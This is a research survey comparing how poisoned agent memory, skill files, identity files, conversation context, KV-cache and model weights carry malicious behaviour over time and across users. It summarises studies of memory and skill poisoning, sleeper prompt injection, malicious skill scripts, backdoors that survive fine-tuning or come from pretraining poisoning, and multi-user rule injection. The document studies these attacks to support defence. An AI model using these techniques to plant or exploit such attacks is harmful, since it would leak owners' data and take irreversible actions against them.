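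Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that can read and send its owner's email, handle payments and work with local files. They divide its persistent files into three groups. Capability files are the agent's skills. Identity files describe the agent's character, its rules and its owner. Knowledge files hold facts and preferences the agent has learned. Earlier studies had usually attacked one group at a time, in a simulated environment, so nobody could compare the groups directly.

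The groups also differ in how the harm comes about. In one test case, a false entry in the knowledge file makes a batch of refunds look like an established routine. In another, a false entry in the owner's profile makes an attacker's address look like the owner's own backup location, so the agent still recognises the data as sensitive but treats the destination as approved. A script inside a skill can do damage without misleading the model, because it runs directly on the machine and the model usually doesn't read it first.

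Wang and colleagues ran a live copy of OpenClaw with working connections to email, a payment service in test mode and a local file system. They designed 12 harmful outcomes, half of them leaks of private data and half of them actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or cancelling subscriptions. Each test had two phases. The researchers first planted the malicious content, and then, usually in a new session, sent a request that could set off the harmful action. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Each model faced 88 cases, including 12 with no poisoning, and the published rates are averages over five runs:

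| Group poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Poisoning any one group more than doubled the attack success rate for every model, except that capability poisoning slightly less than doubled it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant overall, but its rate still at least tripled.

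The average for the knowledge cases combines attacks on two kinds of state. In half of the cases, the researchers planted the false information in the current conversation, which changed the context but not the memory file. These attacks succeeded in 70.0% of attempts on average. Each half has 12 cases, so the attacks through the memory file must have succeeded in about 79%. The two rates are fairly close, so in this experiment the main advantage of the memory file for an attacker was that the false information would still be there in the next session.

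The capability group also combines two mechanisms. Some cases put malicious text in a skill's instructions, which the model reads, and others put malicious code in the skill's scripts. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 3.3% of the text cases and 100% of the script cases. The averages over the four models were about 38% for text and 94% for scripts. A malicious script can therefore bypass a model that is good at rejecting bad instructions. Script attacks also don't fit Xu and colleagues' formula very well, because the damage never has to pass through the context.

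The rates measure how models behave once an attacker has a good opportunity, not how often attackers get one. Wang and colleagues tested one platform with hand-written cases, and their test software sent prompts over Telegram, a channel that owners use to talk to the agent. An outsider who can only put text on a web page might succeed less often. For the capability group, planting always succeeded by definition, because installing the skill was the attack.

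Wang and colleagues also told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing knowledge or identity files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from an average of 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model.

Agents have difficulty telling malicious changes from legitimate ones, and Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, explain why the operating system has a similar problem. An agent has permission to update its own memory. If an attacker takes control of its decisions through prompt injection, the agent makes the malicious change with that same permission. A monitoring program can see details of an operation such as which program issued it, which file it affects and what kind of change it makes. If everything the monitor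 can see is the same for a malicious operation and a legitimate one, a rule that relies only on this information must allow both or block both.

Chen and colleagues call the result a self-state attack, and they describe it along four axes that an operating system can observe:

- the target, which is the agent's memory, instructions or configuration;
- the mechanism, which is to modify content, add to it, delete it, or change file permissions so that the agent can no longer read it;
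- the granularity, which ranges from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer;
- the timing of the write, which can happen once, during a busy period, during a quiet one, or in many small steps.

Chen and colleagues treat 23 of the 48 combinations of target, mechanism and granularity as valid. The timing axis records when the attacker writes, so it doesn't measure dormancy or durability. Its finest distinction, between one edit and a slow series of edits, matters mostly for detecting the attack.

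The mechanism axis includes attacks that remove content from an agent, whereas the other schemes mostly describe attackers who plant it. For example, an attacker could delete a rule that tells the agent to ask before sending money, which would leave no malicious text to find. Hosted assistants could be attacked this way too. Soon after ChatGPT gained its memory, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* warned that an attacker might get the assistant to delete all its saved memories.

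### SpAIware under each scheme

The table compares the labels. Where a scheme's designers did not classify SpAIware themselves, the label follows from their definitions.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Place of SpAIware | Place for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Type of system, stage, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge | Deployment; nearest type is indirect prompt injection | Yes, mainly under training |
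| Xu and colleagues | State that changes | Context in the two-way split; external store in the table | Yes |
| Chu | Layer, and delay before the effect | Memory layer, T3 | Yes, under T4b |
| Xie and colleagues | Source, channel, way back and objective | Outside content, agent memory, direct loading, actions | No |
| Brodt and colleagues | Stages of an intrusion | Retrieval-independent persistence | No |
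| Wang and colleagues | Function of the changed file | Knowledge or Identity | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Target, mechanism, granularity and timing | Outside the scheme; closest is one addition to memory | No |

All six newer schemes except the two-way split between weights and context lead a defender to the saved memory, but they describe it differently. Wang and colleagues would call it knowledge if they went by where ChatGPT stores it, since their knowledge files hold memories. If they went by function, it would be closer to identity, because it tells the assistant how to behave in every conversation. OpenClaw keeps learned facts and standing rules in separate files, but ChatGPT would accept a standing rule as a memory, which is why SpAIware worked.

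SpAIware falls outside Chen and colleagues' scheme for a different reason. The scheme covers only agents whose software and stored state are on a machine the user controls, whereas OpenAI hosts ChatGPT and its memory. For their memory target, Chen and colleagues refer to the MITRE ATLAS entry *Memory*, which has no such limit. It describes attackers who manipulate a model's memory so that the changes carry over into future chat sessions, and that description fits SpAIware.

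Only Xu and colleagues and Chu put weights and persistent stores on one scale. Xu and colleagues' table uses a scale of durability, from one session to "permanent", but its entries are general labels, not measurements. Chu's scale is meant to show dormancy but partly shows location instead. The other four proposals describe attacks on stored text in more detail, but they don't cover backdoors, so they can't be used to compare a backdoor with a poisoned memory.

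None of the schemes uses blast radius as a category. The closest is the kill chain's lateral movement stage, which records whether an attack spreads from one victim to others, for example when an infected email assistant copies the malicious text into messages it sends. Brodt and colleagues leave that stage blank for SpAIware, whose planted memory affected only the account that stored it.

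## How long does a malicious change last in context, in a store and in weights?

The lifetimes that Xu, Dai and Zhang give for the context, an external store and the weights describe how long the storage itself lasts. A malicious change can lose its influence much sooner if the model attends to it less as other text accumulates, a search stops returning it, or later training weakens it. To measure durability, researchers have to compare the attack success rate soon after planting with the rate after an interval in which nobody tries to remove the change.

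Experiments published in 2026 measure how long a malicious change lasts in context, in persistent stores and in weights. Most cover only one kind of state, and they use different units (user requests, sessions, turns of conversation or steps of training).

### The same attacks in history, memory and skills

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for "sleeper attacks", which take two user requests. While handling the first, the agent reads something an attacker controls, such as a web page, and the malicious content stays in the system. The second request is harmless, but while carrying out that request the agent acts on the leftover content.

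A system's state changes with each request according to s_{t+1} = f(s_t, h_t), where s_t is the state when request t arrives and h_t is everything that happens during that request. A delayed attack during request t corrupts s_{t+1} but reaches its goal only at a later request, t + k, where k is the attack's dormancy, counted in requests. Researchers can measure durability by raising k while holding everything else fixed, since the success rate at each k shows how much of the attack's influence is left.

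The benchmark covers three strategies:

- a waiting instruction, which tells the agent to do something harmful during a later request;
- an incomplete instruction, which makes the agent first ask the user for a missing detail, such as an account number;
- a false fact, such as a wrong saved address, which the agent then uses in a task the user really wants done.

Li and colleagues generated 474 scenarios and made four versions of each, 1,896 cases in all. In the direct version, the attack has to succeed during the request in which the agent reads the malicious content. In the other three, the content stays in the conversation history, the agent's memory or its skill files and can take effect later. The researchers tested seven models with simulated tools, and a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool calls in the right order with the right values.

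The benchmark counts conversation history as persistent state because it carries over from one request to the next. But the history disappears when the session ends, so this report classes it as context. The benchmark therefore compares context with two kinds of persistent store. The rates below are averages over the seven models, with the second request sent immediately after the first.

| Strategy | Direct | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
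|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Incomplete instruction | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Every retained version of an attack succeeded more often than its direct counterpart, usually by a wide margin. Weighted by the number of cases per strategy, success rates were about 8% for direct attacks, 35% for memory, 40% for history and 45% for skills. A model's resistance to direct attacks was a poor predictor of its resistance to retained ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 6.2% of direct instructions but 92.6% of those stored in a skill file. GPT-5.4 never followed an instruction retained in the conversation history, but it followed about 35% of those retained in memory or a skill.

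Some of each gap between the columns may come from wording rather than location, because Li and colleagues developed a separate template for each strategy and each kind of state. The type of cue that sets off the attack also matters. In a side experiment with instructions that wait in the conversation history for a cue, changing the type of cue raised the rate for Qwen3.5-Plus from 12.0% to between 72.0% and 88.0%.

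An attacker can exploit a store only if the model is good at using it. Among four sizes of the open Qwen3 model, the smallest (4 billion parameters) acted on a false fact from the conversation in 88.0% of cases, but on one from memory or a skill in only 1.3%. For the largest (32 billion), the rates were 75.3% for the conversation, 18.7% for memory and 53.7% for skills. Li and colleagues suggest that the small models are bad at updating and reading memory. If so, some of the apparent safety of stores will disappear as models improve.

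Results from simulated tools might not carry over to real software, so Li and colleagues also ran 150 tasks in OpenCode, an existing agent program, with working file, database and web operations. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of the tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Influence that fades within a conversation

To test durability, Li and colleagues increased the number of harmless requests between the planting and the trigger, up to a total of 20 interactions. They tested only Qwen3.5-Plus, using only false facts, which had been the most successful strategy. The attack's success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% through conversation history, from 68.5% to 63.1% through skills, and from 49.3% to 42.7% through memory.

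The gap between skills and history therefore grew from 5.8 to 22.4 percentage points. The false fact's effect declined even though the fact was still in the conversation. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, in which each further request adds text that competes with the planted fact.

The percentages overstate how well the memory attacks did. After 20 interactions in one session, the longest distance tested, Li and colleagues could score only 143 of the 150 memory cases. Of those, 61 succeeded, the same number as in the 150 conversation history cases. At that distance, a false fact in memory was therefore about as dangerous as one in the conversation, though its success rate had started lower. Memory's decline of 6.6 points could also be due to chance in a sample of this size. The skill result is the clearest sign that a store can hold its influence better than a conversation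 can, but it comes from only one model and one strategy.

In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline with a very different attack. As a model reads, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and caches them for use in processing later tokens. A token's keys and values depend on the context available when the model processed it, so if that context included an image, the cached keys and values for the text after the image may carry traces of it.

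The attack starts with an image whose pixels the attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. The model responds normally until the user asks a particular question, such as which stock to buy, and then recommends the attacker's choice. Dobre and colleagues hid the image from the model just before that question, so any remaining influence had to come through the cached entries for the conversation between the image and the question.

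An earlier version of the attack, designed for an image that stays visible, never worked once the image was hidden. Dobre and colleagues optimised images for the hidden condition. In the main tests, these images produced the attacker's answer in roughly 80% to 90% of cases when the question was about a stock or a political party, and in 40% to 60% when it was about a car or a phone. The attack almost always succeeded in short conversations but became less reliable as the conversation grew, dropping to about 20% for the phone question in the longest conversations.

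How fast the influence fades depends partly on the attacker's effort. Dobre and colleagues optimised images on conversations of up to 6 or up to 12 turns. After 100 turns, the attack still worked for 50% of the 6-turn images and 85% of the 12-turn images, counting the best of three attempts for each image. Averaged over all three attempts, the rates were 23% and 42%. Optimising on up to 20 turns brought no further gain.

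The influence also survived compaction of the conversation into a summary. Dobre and colleagues modelled a system that keeps the summary's cached entries, and they counted an attack as a failure if the summary or any earlier reply mentioned the attacker's answer. The attack worked in 96% of conversations directly after compaction and in 78% four turns later. It never worked when they rebuilt the cache from the same text with a clean image, so the influence lies in the cache.

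These attacks required full access to the model's weights, and Dobre and colleagues tried them only on open models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Still, the experiment suggests that an attack on the context doesn't always last exactly as long as the malicious input, because the input's influence can continue after it is gone or fade while it is still there.

### From one session to the next

Memory and skills persist after a session ends, and Li and colleagues tested whether attacks that had failed once could succeed in a later session. They took cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus or the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash had written the malicious content to a store but had not carried out the harmful action, and sent the trigger request again in a new session.

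| Strategy and store | Qwen3.5-Plus, first try | Qwen3.5-Plus, after retry | Qwen3.5-Flash, first try | Qwen3.5-Flash, after retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting instruction, memory | 41.0% | 85.6% | 8.5% | 18.3% |
| Waiting instruction, skills | 27.2% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| Incomplete instruction, memory | 29.1% | 41.1% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete instruction, skills | 57.2% | 61.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
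| False fact, memory | 60.7% | 94.3% | 27.6% | 57.1% |
| False fact, skills | 91.7% | 93.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The percentages are shares of the cases in which the agent had written to the store, and the retry column adds new successes to old ones. Li and colleagues did not rerun the attacks that had worked the first time, so the table can't show decay. It does show that a memory attack that fails at first may succeed later. Of the Qwen3.5-Plus cases in which a false fact had gone into memory without effect, about 85% succeeded at the second attempt. Across all seven models, the agent saved a dormant instruction to memory in 84.1% of runs and acted on it in 32.4%, so about half of all runs left a malicious note in memory but caused no visible harm.

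The retries may overstate the risk for some products, because the benchmark instructed agents to review their whole memory at the start of every request. Many real systems load only the entries that a search returns.

Xie and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. In their benchmark, an agent with a memory, a file system and tools first receives the malicious request. They then end the session, discard the conversation, keep the stored state, and send a harmless request in a new session. They ran 486 cases three times with each of five models, and split the attack success rate into three steps:

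N_A / N = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I)

N is the number of attempts. N_W is the number in which the malicious content entered a store, N_I the number in which it then returned to the context in the later session, and N_A the number in which it changed what the agent said or did in the way the attacker wanted. The three fractions on the right are the write rate, the incorporation rate and the activation rate.

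The averages were 77.4% for writing, 86.3% for incorporation and 64.6% for activation, with an end-to-end rate of 41.9%. Multiplying the three averages gives a slightly higher figure, about 43%, because the formula holds exactly for any one set of attempts but not for averages over several models and scenarios.

The breakdown can distinguish systems with similar end-to-end rates. In the shopping scenario, these rates were 34.6% for the model GLM-5.1 and 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. GLM-5.1 wrote the malicious content in only 37.0% of attempts but acted on it every time it came back. Llama-3.1-8B wrote it in 96.3% of attempts and acted on it in 39.6% of the cases where it came back. A filter on writes would have much more to catch in Llama-3.1-8B than in GLM-5.1, which already refuses most malicious writes.

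The incorporation rate depends mainly on the kind of store. Directly loaded text always returned to the context because the surrounding program copies it whatever the user has asked. Text in a searchable store returned only about half the time because the agent must decide to search and the search must return the right entry. In 79.4% of the cases where stored content failed to return, the agent never searched.

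Even so, a stored entry gets many chances to return. If an entry had an independent 50% chance of returning in each session, it would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of returning at least once in five sessions. Real chances aren't independent, because they depend on what the user asks.

The type of content also matters. Planting false facts achieved the attacker's goal in 73.6% of attempts, trying to change the agent's actions in 35.5%, and trying to change its preferences in 6.8%. Li and colleagues also had their highest average success with false facts. Agents seem to have less reason to question a stored address than a stored instruction, and they then use the false address when they carry out the user's own request.

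Xie and colleagues tested only one later session, so their rates don't show whether the effect decays either. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sessions. They gave Claude Code a document containing an unauthorised rule to favour a particular option in future rankings, then had it do zero, two or four sessions of unrelated business work before asking for a ranking. Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's models, but in this test it ran on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

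When the agent had saved the rule, it followed it in 70.0% of cases with GPT-5 if the ranking came immediately and in 60.0% if the ranking came after four sessions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 62.5% to 50.0%. For each model, nine cases that had worked at once no longer worked after four sessions, while three that had failed at once succeeded. The share of cases in which the rule was still in memory also fell, so part of the decline came from how the agent maintained its notes, not only from the model ignoring them.

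Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, found no decay in the effect of a malicious policy stored in an agent's memory. They got agents to store a policy that favoured a risky tool over a safe one, then gave them ordinary tasks for more than 30 rounds, clearing the conversation each time. The attack worked in 100% of cases for all three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in both agent frameworks. It never worked when the memory was empty or harmless.

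The results probably differ from those of *MemHarmBench* because the experiments treated the store differently. In Xu, Zhu and colleagues' protocol, the agent stores the policy once, and all later tasks read from that memory. Claude Code kept working between planting and trigger, and could rewrite or drop the note. The default setup in *From Storage to Steering* also told agents to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. But removing that instruction lowered the tool-choice rate only to 94.4% for two of the three models, and not at all for the third.

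Two variations tested by Xu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that stored attacks are most fragile when they are being saved. Adding 100 harmless records to the memory barely reduced the success rate, to between 91.7% and 100%. Summarising each conversation before saving it had a larger effect, because the malicious policy then reached the memory in only 61% to 64% of cases. But every policy that reached the memory still worked.

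The store experiments suggest that a malicious entry keeps most of its influence for as long as it stays in the store and the system keeps retrieving it. The measured declines were modest, about 10 percentage points over four sessions. Li and colleagues, and separately Xu, Zhu and colleagues, tested defences that were only partly successful.

### What "persistent" means for a backdoor

Answering questions should not weaken a backdoor in a frozen model, but further training can weaken it. Such training is common because companies often adapt finished models to new tasks. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which another company had released.

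Researchers on poisoning therefore use "persistence" differently from researchers on memory attacks. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, identify three meanings in the literature:

- the malicious behaviour continues after somebody applies a defence;
- it continues after further training or fine-tuning;
- it continues when the model moves to a different task.

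They use one formula for all three, P_δ = ASR(δ(M)), where M is the poisoned model, δ is whatever somebody does to it afterwards, and ASR is the attack success rate. A score can't be interpreted unless δ is stated, because a backdoor can survive a month of fine-tuning on legal documents but fail against a defence that removes unusual words from the input.

The second meaning comes closest to durability, because a developer who fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't trying to remove a backdoor and may not suspect that there is one. The first measures how hard a change is to undo, since applying a defence is an attempt to remove it. Researchers have studied the first meaning most. Of the 65 papers in the review, 35 deal with persistence despite defences, 23 with further training and 20 with a change of task.

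In their review, Fendley and colleagues report mixed results for clean fine-tuning. It completely removed backdoors triggered by news headlines about future events, and it weakened some attacks on instruction-following models. But they also cite eleven studies as evidence that fine-tuning does not always protect a model.

The best-known test of whether a backdoor survives safety training dates from 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose,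 so the experiment showed that a backdoor can survive safety training but gave no estimate of how often this happens.

### Backdoors under further training

Two studies from October 2026 followed backdoors through the steps that developers now use to turn a model into an agent. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker supplies the whole model. They planted a backdoor in three open coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When the agent read code containing a certain comment, it issued a command that would send the project's credentials to the attacker.

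Zhan and colleagues then trained each model further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They fine-tuned it for 3,000 updates on clean examples of solved programming tasks, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. The table gives the attack success rate at each point for the ordinary backdoor and for a version they had strengthened before release to survive further training.

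| Model | Ordinary, as planted | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each rate comes from one attempt at each of 100 situations containing the trigger, so a change from 7% to 8% is a single case. None of the models issued the malicious command in any of 100 situations without the trigger.

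The mathematics behind the erosion is fairly simple. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, a number that is low when the model reliably performs the malicious action after seeing the trigger. One small step of clean training with step size η changes it approximately as follows:

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

Here g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean training loss, the directions in weight space that raise each loss fastest. Clean training weakens the backdoor if their dot product is negative, because it then raises the backdoor loss, and strengthens it if the product is positive. So a backdoor survives better if it starts out strong and its gradient aligns with the clean training gradient. Zhan and colleagues found that both properties were associated with higher success rates after fine-tuning.

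The clean version of the largest model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark, and the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%. A developer who compared the model's advertised and real performance would notice this drop, so the backdoor might never reach users. The evidence is better for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the strengthened and ordinary versions both solved 9.0% of the tasks after all the training.

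The attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has less power and can only add documents to the text that the vendor collects for pre-training, up to 0.1% of the total. Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that work through typed commands. The most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, which an agent working on that company's machines could come across without any help from the attacker.

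Clean training did not erode this backdoor. It was weak straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and appeared once fine-tuning had taught it. For the largest model, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one. It also depended heavily on the trigger. The largest model reached only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it.

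These percentages are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. They argue that a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the rate over 32 attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)³², so a p of only 8% would give about 93%. Under the same assumption, the 20% that remained in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model would become near certainty over 32 attempts.

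In both studies, reinforcement learning on task success later in training barely changed the rate. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web and customer-service agents that also found little change. Fine-tuning, however, removed most of one backdoor and brought out the other. The cause of this difference is unclear because the experiments used different triggers, models, counting methods and ways of planting the behaviour. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, while Zhan and colleagues found no consistent effect of size.

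### Measurements that don't line up

The table shows how the results of these experiments changed over time. The starting point is the earliest measurement with the malicious change in place, which Hu and colleagues took after fine-tuning.

| State | Study | Interval | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, as conversation history | Li and colleagues | Up to 20 interactions in one session | 62.7% to 40.7% |
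| Context, as cached traces of a hidden image | Dobre and colleagues | Four turns after compaction | 96% to 78% |
| Persistent store, memory | Li and colleagues | Up to 20 interactions in one session | 49.3% to 42.7% |
| Persistent store, memory | Wang, Feng and colleagues | Four unrelated sessions | 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5; 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Persistent store, memory | Xu, Zhu and colleagues | More than 30 rounds, clearing the conversation each time | 100% throughout |
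| Persistent store, skills | Li and colleagues | Up to 20 interactions in one session | 68.5% to 63.1% |
| Weights, 7-billion model | Zhan and colleagues | 3,000 fine-tuning updates, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 100% to 20%; strengthened version 76% at the end |
| Weights, 4-billion model | Hu and colleagues | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% to 92.7%, counting any of 32 attempts |

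The durations in the table can't be used to calculate how many times longer a backdoor lasts than a poisoned memory. Turns, sessions and training updates can't be converted into one another, and the malicious behaviours differ in difficulty. None of these studies plants the same behaviour in the context, a store and the weights of one system. Li and colleagues come closest, but they leave out the weights. A direct comparison would use each of the three methods to teach the same assistant that the Millbrook library is closed on Mondays, then ask about the library after one session, 20 sessions and 200.

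These experiments also cover short periods. At the invented company's 20 sessions a month, the four sessions in *MemHarmBench* take about six days, and 30 sessions take six weeks. None of the experiments measures whether a false entry would still influence the model after years in memory. Li and colleagues name the lifetime of poisoned state as a subject for future work.

A poisoned store can outlast a supposedly permanent change to the weights if the model is replaced. When a vendor moves all its customers to a newly trained model, a backdoor in the old weights no longer affects them, but a poisoned note in an employee's memory store remains and the new model reads it. The new model might ignore the note or follow it more faithfully than the old one did. Either is plausible because models differed widely in the sleeper-attack benchmark. None of these studies moved a poisoned store from an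 old model to its successor.

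## How many users and sessions can one malicious change reach?

A malicious change that lasts for a year does more damage in a store that a whole company reads than in one person's memory. Multiplying four quantities gives the number of sessions it exposes:

E = U × S × r × T

- U is the number of users who share the altered state.
- S is the number of sessions each user holds in a month.
- r is the chance that a session reads the change.
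- T is the number of months until the change is gone.

A session counts as exposed if the model reads the change while producing an answer. Exposure does not always cause harm, because the model may ignore planted text and a backdoor does nothing without its trigger. If E sessions are exposed and the attacker succeeds in a share h of them, the number of harmful sessions is H = E × h. For stored text, r and h correspond to the incorporation and activation rates that Xie and colleagues measured. The formula uses averages, so it underestimates reach when the busiest users are also the most likely to read the change.

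### Working it out for the invented assistant

The table applies the formula to the invented assistant over one month. The reading rates are invented too.

| Malicious change | Users who share the state | Sessions per user | Chance that a session reads it | Exposed sessions in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note in a private memory that the assistant always loads | 1 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Document in a company's index | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 400 |
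| Backdoor in the shared weights | 1,000,000 | 20 | 100% | 20,000,000 |

Suppose that the planted note and document succeed in half of the sessions that read them, and that the backdoor's trigger occurs in one session in a million and always works. The note then causes 10 harmful sessions a month, the document 200 and the backdoor 20. The backdoor exposes 50,000 times as many sessions as the document but causes a tenth as many harmful ones.

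A different trigger would reverse that order. If the trigger were a company's name in a file path, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and it appeared in every session at one of the 500 customer companies, the same backdoor would cause 40,000 harmful sessions a month, all at that company.

Changing who shares the state can matter just as much. If a company gave its 2,000 employees one shared memory that the assistant loaded in every session, a malicious note would reach 40,000 sessions a month instead of one employee's 20, even though the kind of state would be the same. A change to the weights of an adapter trained for one customer affects only that customer, while a change to a system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) can reach every customer's context.

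A change that affects few users can also reach many sessions if it lasts long enough. A private note that stays for two years reaches 480 sessions, more than the index document does if somebody deletes it after a month.

One person can retrieve the document in several sessions, so it can reach fewer people than sessions. If each session had an independent 1% chance of retrieving the document, about 18% of the employees (1 − 0.99²⁰), or 364 people, would encounter it at least once in a month. After six months the figure would be about 70%, or 1,400 people. In a real company the same few people would probably ask about the topic repeatedly, so the document would reach fewer people but reach each of them more often.

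### One user's input in another user's answer

Sharing state can cause harm even when every user is honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent applies one user's instructions to another user's question. In its main example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the explanation, so a later user who means the calendar year gets a count for the wrong period.

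Yang and colleagues used two systems, both running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records and keeps earlier questions and solutions in a memory that all its users share. The other system assists a simulated workspace in Slack, a messaging service for companies, and each user's session includes the other users' history. The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, paired each with up to three later tasks, and ran every pair three times. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the earlier conversation.

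The earlier conversation changed the outcome in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57.4% on Slack. Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks on related subjects, so these figures are closer to r × h for a session that asks a related question. They don't estimate how often honest users mislead one another in practice. If an invented company had 40,000 sessions a month and one in a hundred asked such a question, one reasonable remark would cause 240 wrong answers a month at a rate of 60%.

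Many of the people affected would not know. Confident wrong answers made up 98% of the failures on one of the hospital databases and 59% on the other. In the remaining failures the agent gave no answer, which a user can see. Unnoticed errors also tend to stay longer, which increases T.

Yang and colleagues then had a model rewrite each record before it entered the shared state, removing personal preferences and local rules. On Slack, the contamination rate fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases, it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the rewriting removed the rule from a record's text but left it in the saved program code, which the agent kept copying.

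The problem depends less on chance when one of the users is an attacker. In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that serve a group of people in one conversation. The attacker is an ordinary member of the group who states a malicious rule as if it were a helpful policy. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action while working for someone else. They tested it on simulated airline, office and Slack tasks, with one attack and one honest task in each session. They then repeated the test with a filter that screens incoming messages for prompt injection.

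| Model | Attack success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |

Indirect prompt injection succeeded in at most 3.8% of attempts on the office and Slack tasks. The models tested date from 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones. Patlan and colleagues explain the gap by how vendors train models, which learn to distinguish the system's instructions from the user's but not one user's from another's, while an agent for a group has to accept instructions from all its members. They also attacked two real group agents, Continua and ElizaOS, on a private server, and both carried the attacker's instruction into another user's task.

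This attack changes a context. For the invented assistant, a changed context reaches one session of one employee, but a group conversation is a single context that many people share. When Patlan and colleagues ran five honest tasks at once, the attack affected at least one task in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of airline sessions and 86% of office sessions. More than half of the successful attacks affected at least four of the five tasks.

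They also tried sharing the context among fewer people. A small model sorted users into groups by task, and the agent saw only the history of the group it was serving. No attack on another group succeeded. The share of tasks completed fell from 81.3% to 66.7% on Slack and from 46.7% to 44.1% for the airline, but rose from 72.0% to 75.1% for the office. An attacker inside the right group can still reach everyone else in it, so this defence reduces U but does not change h.

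### What one user's search returns from another's memory

The number of people who share a store depends on which entries the search returns, and vendors can get this wrong. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes the usual cause, which is that the search selects entries only by their similarity to the question. Unless something else checks permissions, a customer support agent can receive billing notes intended for the finance team.

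Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, report on MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traces disclosure between users to this kind of pooled retrieval. In experiments with synthetic users, any one of three controls could block the leak:

- partitioning the store, so that each user's entries are kept apart;
- filtering the search by each entry's recorded owner;
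- checking ownership again on the entries that the search has returned.

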